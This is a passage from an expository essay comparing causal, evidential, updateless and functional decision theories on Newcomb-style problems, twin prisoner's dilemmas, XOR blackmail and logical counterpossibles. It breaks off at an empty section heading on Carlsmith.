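All these proposals raise the question of why an agent who has not bound herself should act as though she had. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. An agent who followed CDT or EDT and heard about the transparent boxes early enough would pay for a device that forced her to leave the $1,000 behind. The device helps only by making her behaviour predictable, so someone who would predictably leave the $1,000 without it gets the same money and saves the price of the device.

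Gauthier makes the same argument about the toxin puzzle, in a version where the reward is $1,000,000. Suppose the agent could convince the donor of her intention by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. The money would make that worthwhile. Simply deciding to drink would get her the same reward without the bad night, so he thinks that deciding must be rational too, and that she should then drink.

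The usual objection is that a reason to acquire a disposition is not a reason to act on it. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out the two steps in Gauthier's earlier book, *Morals by Agreement*. First, it is rational to become disposed to cooperate with others who are similarly disposed, because having the disposition is beneficial. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) accepts that it can be rational to cause oneself to have a disposition, but holds that acting on it may still be irrational. He points out that it could also be in someone's interests to be disposed to carry out her threats. If the second step were valid, she would have to carry out a threat that had already failed, even though doing so would harm her and bring no benefit.

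Gauthier's later test avoids much of this difficulty, but full updatelessness does not. His main reply is that the objection leaves a rational agent having to outwit her own rationality. He admits this position is consistent, and claims only that an account of rationality that does not defeat itself is preferable. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect the correct theory to recommend its own use, whereas CDT would recommend that an agent stop following it in future problems of this kind. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time in this way.

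Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, because without one she will take both. This is awkward for EDT but counts little against CDT in this case, since a causal theorist takes both boxes with or without a blindfold.

The precommitment argument is weakest at the moment of choice. Installing a device before the forecast helps to cause a full box, but leaving $1,000 behind after seeing a full box only loses the agent $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues describe an agent who has made no commitment, finds herself in the problem, decides to act as she would have committed herself to act, and has a 99% chance of leaving as a millionaire. That is her chance before she looks. Once she sees a full box, she is sure of at least $1,000,000 whichever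 act she chooses. The conclusion that she should take one box therefore also depends on the assumption that her act should be judged from the standpoint she had before looking.

To the complaint that an agent should act on her current beliefs instead, Meacham replies that this begs the question if "should" means what standard decision theory recommends. He holds that his theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. By that measure the evidence is mixed, because the theory's advice seems right in the hitchhiker's case but wrong when the boxes are transparent.

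Updateless CDT shares Spohn's timing problem. The arrows in its graph stand for physical causes, but the agent compares what would have followed if she had had one rule or another since before the forecast, and she cannot now bring that about. Meacham mentions a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born. Even a causal theorist who could bind herself would then take both boxes, because no commitment of hers could have influenced the forecast. Updateless CDT would also recommend taking both boxes, because whatever the predictor relied on would be a common cause of the forecast and her rule, like the gene in Sobel's version. An intervention on the rule would favour one box in this case only if the graph had an arrow from the rule to the forecast that did not stand for a physical cause.

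## Functional decision theory and logical dependence

Updateless CDT takes account of a forecast or a copy's choice only if the agent's rule physically influences it. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) introduced another kind of connection by adding the outputs of computations to the causal graph. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, restates this idea in a form close to CDT.

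### Computations as nodes

In Yudkowsky's example, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. No signal could travel between them in time. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and knows that they work, but she hasn't done the multiplication. A reliable source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

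She might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the screen in Mongolia shows 669,186, and the same for a bet that the screen on Neptune shows 669,168. But she would not pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if both happen. If the screens were independent, this bet would be worth $25.

An ordinary common cause can't explain this correlation. The calculators may come from the same factory, but she already knows the complete state of both machines, which should screen off anything the factory contributed. If the machines rolled dice instead, full knowledge of their starting conditions would leave no correlation between the results. The calculators' results remain correlated for her because she doesn't know the answer to a piece of arithmetic.

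Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow to each screen. Nobody can observe this node directly, so a person learns its value from a physical process that carries out the calculation, such as a third calculator or a pencil and paper. The arrows describe her uncertainty and do not imply that numbers act on screens. Her uncertainty behaves as if the product were a common cause, because once she learns it, she can learn nothing more about one screen by looking at the other.

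He then treats an agent's decision as the output of a computation too. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Andy's mind runs on a computer. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., puts the copy through the experiment, and fills box B if the copy takes only that box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. The graph is:

- Output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice → Payoff
- Output of Andy's computation → Copy's choice → Box B → Payoff

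An observer who knew Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. might still be unsure what he would choose, but she would expect the two choices to match. Yudkowsky points out that a causal decision theorist watching Andy would expect this too. But when she plays the game herself, she imagines her own choice changing while her copy's stays the same. Yudkowsky objects that she has switched to a different graph only because she is now the player.

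A causal decision theorist can answer that predicting a choice and making one are different tasks, and that CDT lets her believe in the correlation without using it to value her acts. Yudkowsky accepts that drawing the graph his way does not commit anyone to his decision rule. Under that rule, the agent returns the output of her own computation that would go with the highest expected utility.

The graph works best for an exact copy of the agent. For a predictor who is right 999 times in 1,000, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and adds a probability of error. He calls his reasoning for this somewhat ad hoc, because Bayesian networks are poorly suited to uncertainty about how mathematical statements are related.

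### Subjunctive dependence

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. In their example, two calculators are adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure of seeing it on the other, unless one malfunctions. Two calculators on Earth have some history in common, but calculators would also agree if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, on opposite sides of the universe.

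Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her writing depends on its output both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, neither color depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

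FDT uses subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causal dependence. The agent's decision function takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She supposes in turn that the function returns each possible output, adjusts everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and holds the rest fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the things she adjusts include the predictor's model of her.

FDT treats the predictor differently from the smoking lesion because the predictor's forecast depends on what the agent's function outputs, while the lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the smoking graph with two functions, one for people who like smoking and one for people who don't. The lesion determines which function an agent runs, but it doesn't affect what either function outputs, and neither output affects the lesion.

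An agent who has the lesion but doesn't know it sets the output of the function she is running. If p is her probability of having the lesion, smoking is better by p × $1,000, because her function controls her act only if she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is the same either way. FDT therefore recommends both smoking and taking one box, a combination that neither standard theory allows.

### The equation

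Written side by side, the two theories choose

- CDT: the act a that maximises E[U | do(Act = a), x]
- FDT: the act a that maximises E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph and x for what she has observed. FDT needs G to be a logical-causal graph, with arrows from the outputs of computations as well as arrows for physical causes. The expression FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets names the node in G that represents what her decision function returns when given P, G and x. G therefore contains a reference to itself. This is harmless, because she can name an output without knowing what it is, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

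CDT sets the node for the physical act, whereas FDT sets the node for the function's output, so any system that runs or models the function changes along with the agent's act. In Newcomb's problem, FDT therefore gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

The theories also treat observations differently. A CDT agent who sees x conditions on it, whereas an FDT agent sets the node for her function's output on input x. She can still respond to what she sees, because each possible observation has its own node. If it is raining, she sets the output for rain, which controls her act only in situations where it rains. But she does not treat x as settled when she compares her options, so she, like an updateless CDT agent, leaves the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent and full. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent selects a whole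 policy, though they think this matters only in some problems with several agents.

An FDT agent can foresee that she will take one box, which makes her 99% sure that box B is full. A two-boxer might expect her to then take the other box too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she compares her options by asking what would be the case if her function returned "two boxes". In that case the forecast would probably have been different and the box empty. She is confident that the box is full because she expects to take only one, so her confidence gives her no reason to take both.

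Proponents of FDT can accept the fourth premise of the dominance argument, that the contents of box B do not depend causally on the agent's act. They reject the fifth premise, which requires only causal independence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a different dominance principle, in which the agent holds subjunctive dependencies constant. They think every decision theory has its own dominance principle, so appealing to dominance cannot decide between the theories.

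### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin distinguishes FDT from updateless CDT. The agent and her twin know that they reason in the same way. They choose in separate rooms and cannot communicate.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. CDT holds the twin's choice fixed, so the agent defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000.

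An FDT agent treats her choice and the other player's as outputs of the same function. If the function returns "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000; if it returns "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because she would be glad to learn that she had. The two theories differ when the correlation is a coincidence. An FDT agent would defect against a stranger whose past choices only happened to match hers.

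FDT can recommend cooperating even when the other player is unlikely to be a twin. Suppose the other player runs the agent's function with probability r and otherwise chooses independently. Cooperating then raises her expected payoff by r × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so FDT recommends it whenever r is above one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the reasoning to groups. Ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone in the group follows CDT, nobody votes unless they already expect the others to. If they all follow FDT, each votes because she recognises that the others will reason as she does.

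### XOR blackmail

FDT and EDT both take one box and both cooperate with a twin, so it takes another kind of case to show that FDT is not just EDT in different terms. Yudkowsky and Soares use one they call XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and what she would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000, and the predictor sends it only if exactly one of these holds:

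- there are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter
- there are termites, and she will not pay on receiving it.

The letter explains all this, and the predictor never errs. Suppose that one house in ten has termites.

| | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if the letter comes | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
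| Refuses if the letter comes | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $100,000 |

An EDT agent who receives the letter conditions on it and pays, because paying then means that there are no termites and she loses only $1,000, whereas refusing means that there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. Her disposition to pay has no effect on the termites. It only means that she gets the letter when her house has no termites, and then loses $1,000 for nothing.

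The tickle defence does not help her, because she pays even with perfect self-knowledge, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. However, her mistake depends on taking the letter as given. If she chose a rule before any letter could arrive, her choice would not be evidence about termites, and conditioning on it would give the figures in the table. The case therefore counts against EDT with ordinary updating, but not against an updateless version of EDT.

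CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A CDT agent with termites believes that if she had paid, the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and she would be $1,000 poorer. The letter would then be false, even though the predictor is infallible. An FDT agent believes that the termites would still be there, but that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter.

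FDT also refuses in a second case, where CDT pays. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless she sends $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only after predicting that she would pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT both prefer losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent considers what her function returns on receiving the demand. If it returns "pay", she gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", she gets blackmailed only when the predictor errs. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so she refuses, even in the rare case where the demand has reached her by mistake and refusing will cost her $1,000,000. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, but that would cost her only $110 on average.)

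### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's function returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, every counterpossible is trivially true, because there is no possible world where its "if" clause holds. "If my function returned 'two boxes', the box would be empty" would then be true, but so would "If my function returned 'two boxes', the box would be full". FDT works only if the first is true and the second is false.

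Yudkowsky and Soares say that the lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning about counterpossibles is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* treats this gap as one of the theory's central challenges.

They defend this reasoning on the grounds that people already use it. For example, mathematicians work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. Yudkowsky had earlier accepted that a timeless agent considers impossible worlds, since all but one of the outputs she considers are impossible, but argued that she does not yet know which ones. A CDT agent in Andy's position, by contrast, imagines two runs of the same computation giving different results, which she can already see is impossible.

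This works while the agent is still deliberating. It is harder to defend once she can see where her reasoning leads, as she easily can in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky answers that she does not know her decision as a logical fact as long as there is any chance that more thought would change it. The equation avoids the difficulty in another way. An intervention sets the node and follows only the arrows out of it, drawing no other consequences from the false statement. This prevents contradictions from spreading, but only because whoever drew the graph has already decided what would change.

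It isn't obvious what else would be different if a mathematical or logical fact were different. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal website, uses the example of 6288 + 1048 not being 7336. Perhaps "1048" would refer to some other number, or perhaps the digits on one side of the equals sign would be in base 16. Similarly, if FDT recommended taking two boxes, it might be a different procedure throughout, or the same procedure with an exception for this one input. The choice matters because another player who faces a slightly different problem would act as before if only this input is an exception, but may act differently if the whole procedure is different.

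Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has the same problem, since a deterministic agent can perform only one act but must imagine performing others to apply CDT. They conclude that any objection to "controlling" a function's output applies equally to a deterministic agent's control of her act. But the parallel is incomplete. An agent who is going to take one box might have taken two if the past had been slightly different or a nerve had misfired, whereas 6288 and 1048 could not have had a different sum.

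Schwarz asks why FDT requires the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes in this problem, which is false if she is a one-boxer, but possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant, in which she asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor models the function she really has, so she would also have to imagine the model behaving differently.

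Their objection is not very persuasive when the predictor has studied the agent, because if she had been a different kind of person, the predictor would have had something different to study. That is ordinary causal reasoning. The objection is more persuasive in the twin case. If she had been a defector, nothing physical would have made her twin a defector too. Schwarz's supposition would lead her to cooperate only if she could suppose that her twin was different too, which requires some further link between them.

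### Finding the logical arrows

FDT needs a graph before it can use its equation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to infer the arrows for physical causes from observation and experiment. An experimenter can turn the knob on a gas grill and watch the flame, but nobody can set the product of 678 and 987 to a new value and see what changes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no comparable method exists for logical arrows. They call finding one perhaps the theory's largest open problem, and do not know whether Pearl's framework can solve it.

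*Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post from 2026, tries to fill the gap, beginning with a new definition of the intervention. In a logical-causal graph, an agent may already have observed something downstream of her act, which cannot happen in an ordinary causal graph because nothing downstream has happened yet. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a driver takes the agent to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him. When she decides whether to pay, she already knows that she is in the city, and this is downstream of the output "my algorithm pays". If she only cuts the arrows into that output and sets it, her observation stays in place and she keeps the money. The post therefore has her first forget everything she has observed downstream of the output, and then set it.

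| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Doesn't pay the driver | Pays the driver |
| Leave the incoming arrows | Doesn't pay the driver (ordinary EDT) | Pays the driver |

The bottom right cell contains an evidential theory with a logical kind of forgetting. The post's author is unsure whether this theory is better or worse than the one in the cell above, although the final proposal cuts the arrows.

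The post uses conditional independence, which also constrains ordinary causal graphs, to find the arrows. The agent guesses a graph intuitively, checks whether her probabilities for the logical facts show the independences that the graph implies, and revises it if they don't. This works only if she is uncertain about the facts, since a statement she is sure of is independent of everything. So she needs a way to return to a state in which she did not know them. One suggestion is to consult the earlier probabilities of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time.

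On another suggestion, which does not require ignorance, two facts are dependent if their shortest proofs share some structure, so that a proof of both together is shorter than the two separate proofs combined. The post proposes extending this to looser arguments, since people are often confident of things they can't prove.

Neither suggestion is a procedure for deriving the graph. The author admits that the first step relies on intuition and that different graphs can fit the same probabilities, but hopes that a rich enough set of variables will usually settle the direction of an arrow. A commenter raised a problem with the measure based on proofs. One fact can make another less likely, but having a proof of one never makes the other harder to prove, so the measure would miss negative dependence. An agent deciding about the boxes needs to know whether an output makes a full box more or less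 likely, and she cannot learn this from shared structure in the proofs.

Letting one decision stand for many copies creates another problem for the proposal. Suppose an agent wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and never remembers any other waking. On one view, finding herself awake should raise her probability of tails to two thirds. If she also reasons that she will make the same bet at both tails wakings, she counts the second waking again and accepts odds of 4 to 1 on tails, when 2 to 1 would be right. To prevent this, the agent in the post never updates on observations. The author regrets this, but one commenter sees nothing wrong with it and thinks that not updating resolves the problem.

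### Why not use evidential decision theory?

Since so much remains to be constructed, it would be simpler to use an updateless EDT, which needs no logical arrows. The post holds that a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason, but leaves it "very uncertain" whether the right reasons are evidential or logical-causal. It tests this with a logical form of XOR blackmail. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that either she will die soon or she will burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of her death, even in a logical-causal graph, so the version of FDT that cuts incoming arrows keeps the $10, while the evidential version burns it. Anyone who thinks she should keep the money because burning it would not save her has a reason to want logical arrows.

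Even this case is not decisive. The author doubts that an agent who never updates on observations could find such a proof unless burning the money really were connected with her death. She might also refuse because she would have committed to refusing before she found the proof, which an evidential theorist can accept. A commenter also objects to the method of comparing verdicts on cases. On this view, if the aim is to capture the right reasons, one should ask what it means for a decision to have good consequences, and such comparisons do not answer that question.

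The post rejects physical CDT more firmly. In one of its examples, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a button at a cost of $1, and the agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press. A copy that expects the others not to press would only lose $1 by pressing, so under CDT it does nothing. A commenter replies that CDT can permit pressing if the copies can randomise. If each presses with a probability of about 99.95%, there is a 0.1% chance that exactly one of the other two presses, in which case the third copy's choice decides whether the agent wins. The expected gain from pressing is then $1, which equals its cost, so CDT permits it. The commenter adds that CDT also permits never pressing. The agent in the post's example is deterministic, however, so its copies cannot randomise.

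### Whether two systems compute the same function

Even with a method for finding logical arrows, there would have to be a fact for the arrows to represent. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign where the ordinary one would not, and omits it where the ordinary one would show it. The two machines compute different functions if the minus sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill objects that, since nothing inside the machines settles which interpretation is right, subjunctive dependence would rest on how people interpret them, which seems the wrong sort of thing to determine whether someone should take one box.

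Defenders of FDT can answer that the functions need not count as identical, because anyone who knows what one machine shows can work out what the other shows. Even if the functions count as different, the foreign machine calculates the ordinary sum and then reverses the sign, so its output still depends on the sum. In a decision problem, the payoffs also settle much of the interpretation. If one twin presses a left-hand button to cooperate and the other presses a right-hand button, the payoff table shows that they have done the same thing.

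Yudkowsky had already relaxed the requirement that the systems be exactly alike. As a schoolboy, Carl Friedrich Gauss is supposed to have used a shortcut to add the numbers from 1 to 100, getting 5050, the same answer as a pupil who added them one by one. A predictor can likewise foresee Andy's choice by a shorter method than Andy uses to make it. The predictor also doesn't need to reproduce details that make no difference to Andy, such as the colour of the walls. If 1,000 Andys are simulated in rooms of various colours and 999 take one box, the real Andy very probably will too.

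These replies deal with notation and differences in method, but they leave a harder question about systems whose outputs merely agree. In the twin dilemma, a machine that always prints "cooperate" gives the same output as an FDT agent's function. Yet the agent should defect against the machine, because it would print "cooperate" whatever she did. To deny that the machine computes the same function as the agent, one has to say that its output would have stayed the same if her function had returned "defect". That claim is a counterpossible, and the notion of computing the same function was supposed to help explain which counterpossibles are true.

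One can try to avoid the circle by comparing how the systems behave across many problems. The machine fails this test because it cooperates even when cooperating brings no benefit, while an exact copy passes. Most real systems fall between these cases, including the ten voters, who may all follow FDT but differ in their beliefs, goals and habits of thought. Two of them might agree on nine problems out of ten, but that would not by itself show whether they would still agree on the tenth if one of them reasoned differently. In the twin dilemma, FDT recommends cooperating if the chance that the other player runs the agent's function is above one in a thousand. If there is no fact about whether the other player runs it, the agent has nothing to assign that probability to.

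## What "acausal" means and which theories it fits

People call FDT acausal partly because its graphs have an arrow from the output of a computation to a machine that runs it, and that arrow does not represent a physical influence. They also use the word for anyone who takes one box because she expects it to be full, whatever causal graph she uses. The word covers three different claims, and a theory can accept one while rejecting another.

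### Three claims

- Backward causation: a present act causes a past event, such as the filling of box B.
- Reasons beyond the act: events that an act does not cause can help to justify it.
- Reasons beyond the agent: events that no physical state of the agent causes can help to justify her act. Her physical states include her intention, her habits, and the brain or program that produces them.

This division is not standard, and the table's labels are an interpretation of the theories, not terms that their authors use. A "yes" means that the theory allows such reasons, though it may not need them in every problem.

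| | Backward causation | Reasons beyond the act | Reasons beyond the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | No | No |
| Spohn's theory | No | Yes | No |
| Updateless CDT | No | Yes | No |
| EDT | No | Yes | Yes, wherever her act is evidence of the event |
| FDT | No | Yes | Yes, where the event depends on her function's output |

None of the five theories needs backward causation. Spohn's reduced graph has an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction, but he calls it a "shadow arrow", left over when the decision that caused both is removed from the graph. An FDT agent doesn't believe she changes the prediction either. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she cannot imagine her act today differing from a sufficiently competent prediction made yesterday, just as she cannot imagine a sum having one answer this week and another the next.

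Picking up one box does not put money in it, but on all four theories other than CDT, the money helps explain why the agent should pick up only one. Spohn and the updateless causal theorist can add that her decision, or her rule, helped put the money there. If acausal reasoning means weighing an option partly by events it does not physically cause, these two theorists reason acausally when the option is an act, but not when it is a decision or a rule. Spohn lets an evidential relation count only when the agent's intention is the common cause behind it.

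Only EDT and FDT let an agent act on connections to things she cannot causally affect, and they accept different connections. In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent pays because paying is a sign that her house has no termites, though nothing about her affects termites. An FDT agent ignores that correlation, but she would cooperate with a twin on the other side of the universe because the same decision function produces both their choices.

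The smoking lesion falls between these claims. An EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion, a physical state of hers that causes cancer, even though smoking itself does not. This hardly makes her reasoning better, since she doesn't control whether she has the lesion. A physical cause inside the agent helps Spohn or the updateless causal theorist only if the agent also chooses that cause.

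### Six theories on three problems

MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by how they calculate expected utility and how they treat observations. To calculate expected utility, an evidential theory conditions on the act, a causal theory intervenes on a graph of physical causes, and a functional theory intervenes on a logical-causal graph. An "updateful" theory evaluates acts, taking the agent's observations as given, whereas an updateless theory evaluates rules without taking those observations as given. Combining these features gives six theories, including an updateful FDT that MacDermott and colleagues had not seen in the earlier literature.

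| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

(One sentence in their paper has CDT taking one box when the boxes are transparent. This is a slip, since the argument around it and their own table both give two boxes.)

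The transparent-boxes column shows two-boxing for every updateful theory and one-boxing for every updateless theory. The twin column shows defection for the two theories limited to physical arrows and cooperation for the others. Being updateless makes no difference against a twin, because neither player observes anything before choosing. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this holds for a twin version of any game in which each player chooses once, without observing anything.

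The six theories produce only four distinct rows. EDT matches updateful FDT, and updateless EDT matches FDT, so we cannot tell from these three problems whether an agent is following correlations or logical dependence. EDT and updateful FDT do differ in XOR blackmail. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT and FDT differ only in problems that philosophers regard as questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion. They conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

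Updateless CDT is the only theory that takes one box in both of Newcomb's problems and then defects against a twin. In the graphs for the boxes, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. In the physical graph for the twins, both rules come from the same source code:

- Source code → Agent's rule → Agent's choice
- Source code → Twin's rule → Twin's choice

Setting the agent's rule cuts it off from the source code but doesn't change her twin's rule. In FDT's logical-causal graph, MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the agent's rule to her twin's. They explain that they are modelling one agent's point of view, and that one could instead draw each rule as influencing the other. If the twin drew the graph, the arrow would point the other way, whereas the direction of a physical arrow doesn't depend on who draws it. Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem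 by using one node for the shared computation, with an arrow to each player, but those arrows still aren't physical.

Scott Garrabrant's informal scheme for classifying decision theories separately distinguishes an agent who thinks she is choosing only for herself, here and now, from one who thinks she is choosing for all agents like her in situations like hers. MacDermott and colleagues see no use for this distinction in an evidential theory, because evidence about what she does is also evidence about what similar agents do. But in a theory that intervenes, the distinction determines which variables change along with her choice.

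### Changing what the predictor reads

Updateless CDT gives different answers in Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma because the correlation begins at the agent's rule in one case and further back in the other. Moving this starting point shows how far each theory can get with physical arrows. Suppose that the agent's act comes at the end of a chain of physical causes:

- Source code → Rule → Intention → Act

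For a human, "source code" means whatever in her brain and upbringing produced the rule. The predictor examines one link, predicts her choice with 99% accuracy, and fills the opaque box as usual. Setting a link changes that link and everything to its right, but nothing to its left. So a theory that uses only physical arrows recommends taking one box if the predictor examines the link the theory sets or a later one, and taking both otherwise.

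In the last row of the table, a twin replaces the predictor. The twin's makers have never had any contact with the agent's makers, but both happened to write the same program.

| What she faces | Set the act (CDT) | Set the intention (Spohn) | Set the rule (updateless CDT) | Set the source code | Set the function's output (FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor reads her intention | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box | One box |
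| Predictor reads her rule | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Predictor reads her source code | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Twin with no shared history | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

As in the earlier graphs, taking one box is better by $979,000 where an intervention affects the forecast, and taking both is better by $1,000 where it does not.

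Spohn would dispute the second row. A predictor who scans the agent before she has heard of the boxes can read an intention about them only if she was already committed to one. Spohn thinks she was, so in effect he moves his decision node back to the rule. This would not help if the predictor had worked from her source code, because the code precedes the commitment too.

The third row resembles the case where the forecast is made before the agent is born, in which updateless CDT also takes both boxes. The agent's program causes both her rule and the prediction, as it does for the twins. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph, by contrast, the prediction depends on the rule itself.

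An agent may not know which link the predictor read. Suppose she follows updateless CDT and gives probability q to its having been her rule rather than her source code. A rule of taking one box is then better by

q × $979,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000,

which is positive if q is above roughly one in a thousand. So even a small chance of physical influence is enough for her to take one box. In the last row there is no such chance. Nothing that happens to the agent or her makers can affect the twin.

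Under EDT, an agent takes one box or cooperates in all four rows, provided that her act is evidence about the forecast or the twin. The tickle defence would remove that evidence in every row, because an agent who already knows her intention learns nothing more about the forecast or the twin from the act itself. She would then take both boxes or defect under EDT.

FDT's column also depends on how the predictor uses the source code. FDT recommends taking one box if the predictor works out the program's output. If the predictor only looked up who wrote the program, and knew that this company's programs usually take one box, the forecast would not depend on the function the program computes. FDT would then treat the company's name like the lesion and recommend taking two boxes.

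### Whether the source code is up to the agent

Setting the source code gives the same answers as FDT in the first three rows. It also makes the agent cooperate with a twin that runs a copy of her program, because the shared program is upstream of both agents' choices. Every arrow involved represents physical causation. A programmer who followed ordinary CDT would reason this way when deciding what to release. If she knew that a predictor would download her program and then test it on the boxes, she would write one that took only box B.

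The program, by contrast, deliberates after its code exists and the predictor has a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat an argument of Yudkowsky's that gives one way to tell whether something was ever open to influence. Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding contracts. The first commits her to taking one box and takes effect before the prediction. The second commits her to not smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would sign the first because it makes a full box more likely, and refuse the second because it would not protect her.

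The argument identifies the physical arrows in the four rows. If the predictor is going to read the agent's intention or rule, a contract signed before the scan would help. If the predictor reads the source code, the contract has to change the code before the predictor copies it, so perhaps only the programmer could sign in time. No contract helps against a twin with no shared history, no matter who signs it or how early.

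Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish having a say in which decision procedure one implements from having a say in what it outputs, and they think it far less plausible to deny an agent the second than the first. They therefore ask an FDT agent to hold her program fixed and suppose that it returns something else, not to choose her source code. The output is arguably up to her, because she is carrying out the calculation, but all except one of the outputs she considers are mathematically impossible. An agent choosing her source code would instead suppose that she had been a different program, which is physically possible but was never up to her.

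### Spohn's node and the logical node

Spohn's decision node and FDT's output node have the same place in a graph of Newcomb's problem. Each is a parent of both the act and the prediction, so intervening on it changes both. But Spohn's node represents a decision, an event in one person's head that happens at a certain time and that a persuasive friend could change. FDT's node represents the output of a function, which has no date or location and which nobody can change. Yudkowsky and Soares say they remain agnostic about what sort of thing a computation is.

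They explain the contrast between CDT and FDT using the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. For example, a word printed twice on a page is one type with two tokens. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, her own act on this occasion. An FDT agent intervenes on the type, which also has a token in the predictor's model of her. By this standard Spohn's theory belongs with CDT, because the decision in his theory is also a token, though it comes before the act.

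The difference matters when there are two players. Each twin has its own decision node, and setting one doesn't affect the other unless an arrow representing a physical influence connects them. Spohn's earlier case for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma also used reflexive graphs, so it seems not to support cooperation when nothing physical connects the players. An output node, by contrast, has an arrow to every system that computes the function, no matter how far apart they are.

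The output node also avoids Spohn's timing problem. A simulation run yesterday and a deliberation going on today can have the same output, so the agent need not have been committed to one box before she heard of the problem. Spohn needs that early commitment, and he says that she has it "simply by being rational". This brings his node closer to FDT's, since any number of agents can meet the same standard of rationality. If rationality does commit her to one box, then to evaluate two-boxing she has to imagine either that she had been irrational, which is still a physical difference in her, or that rationality had required something else, which is a counterpossible much like the ones FDT relies on.

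### Carlsmith's case for controlling the past

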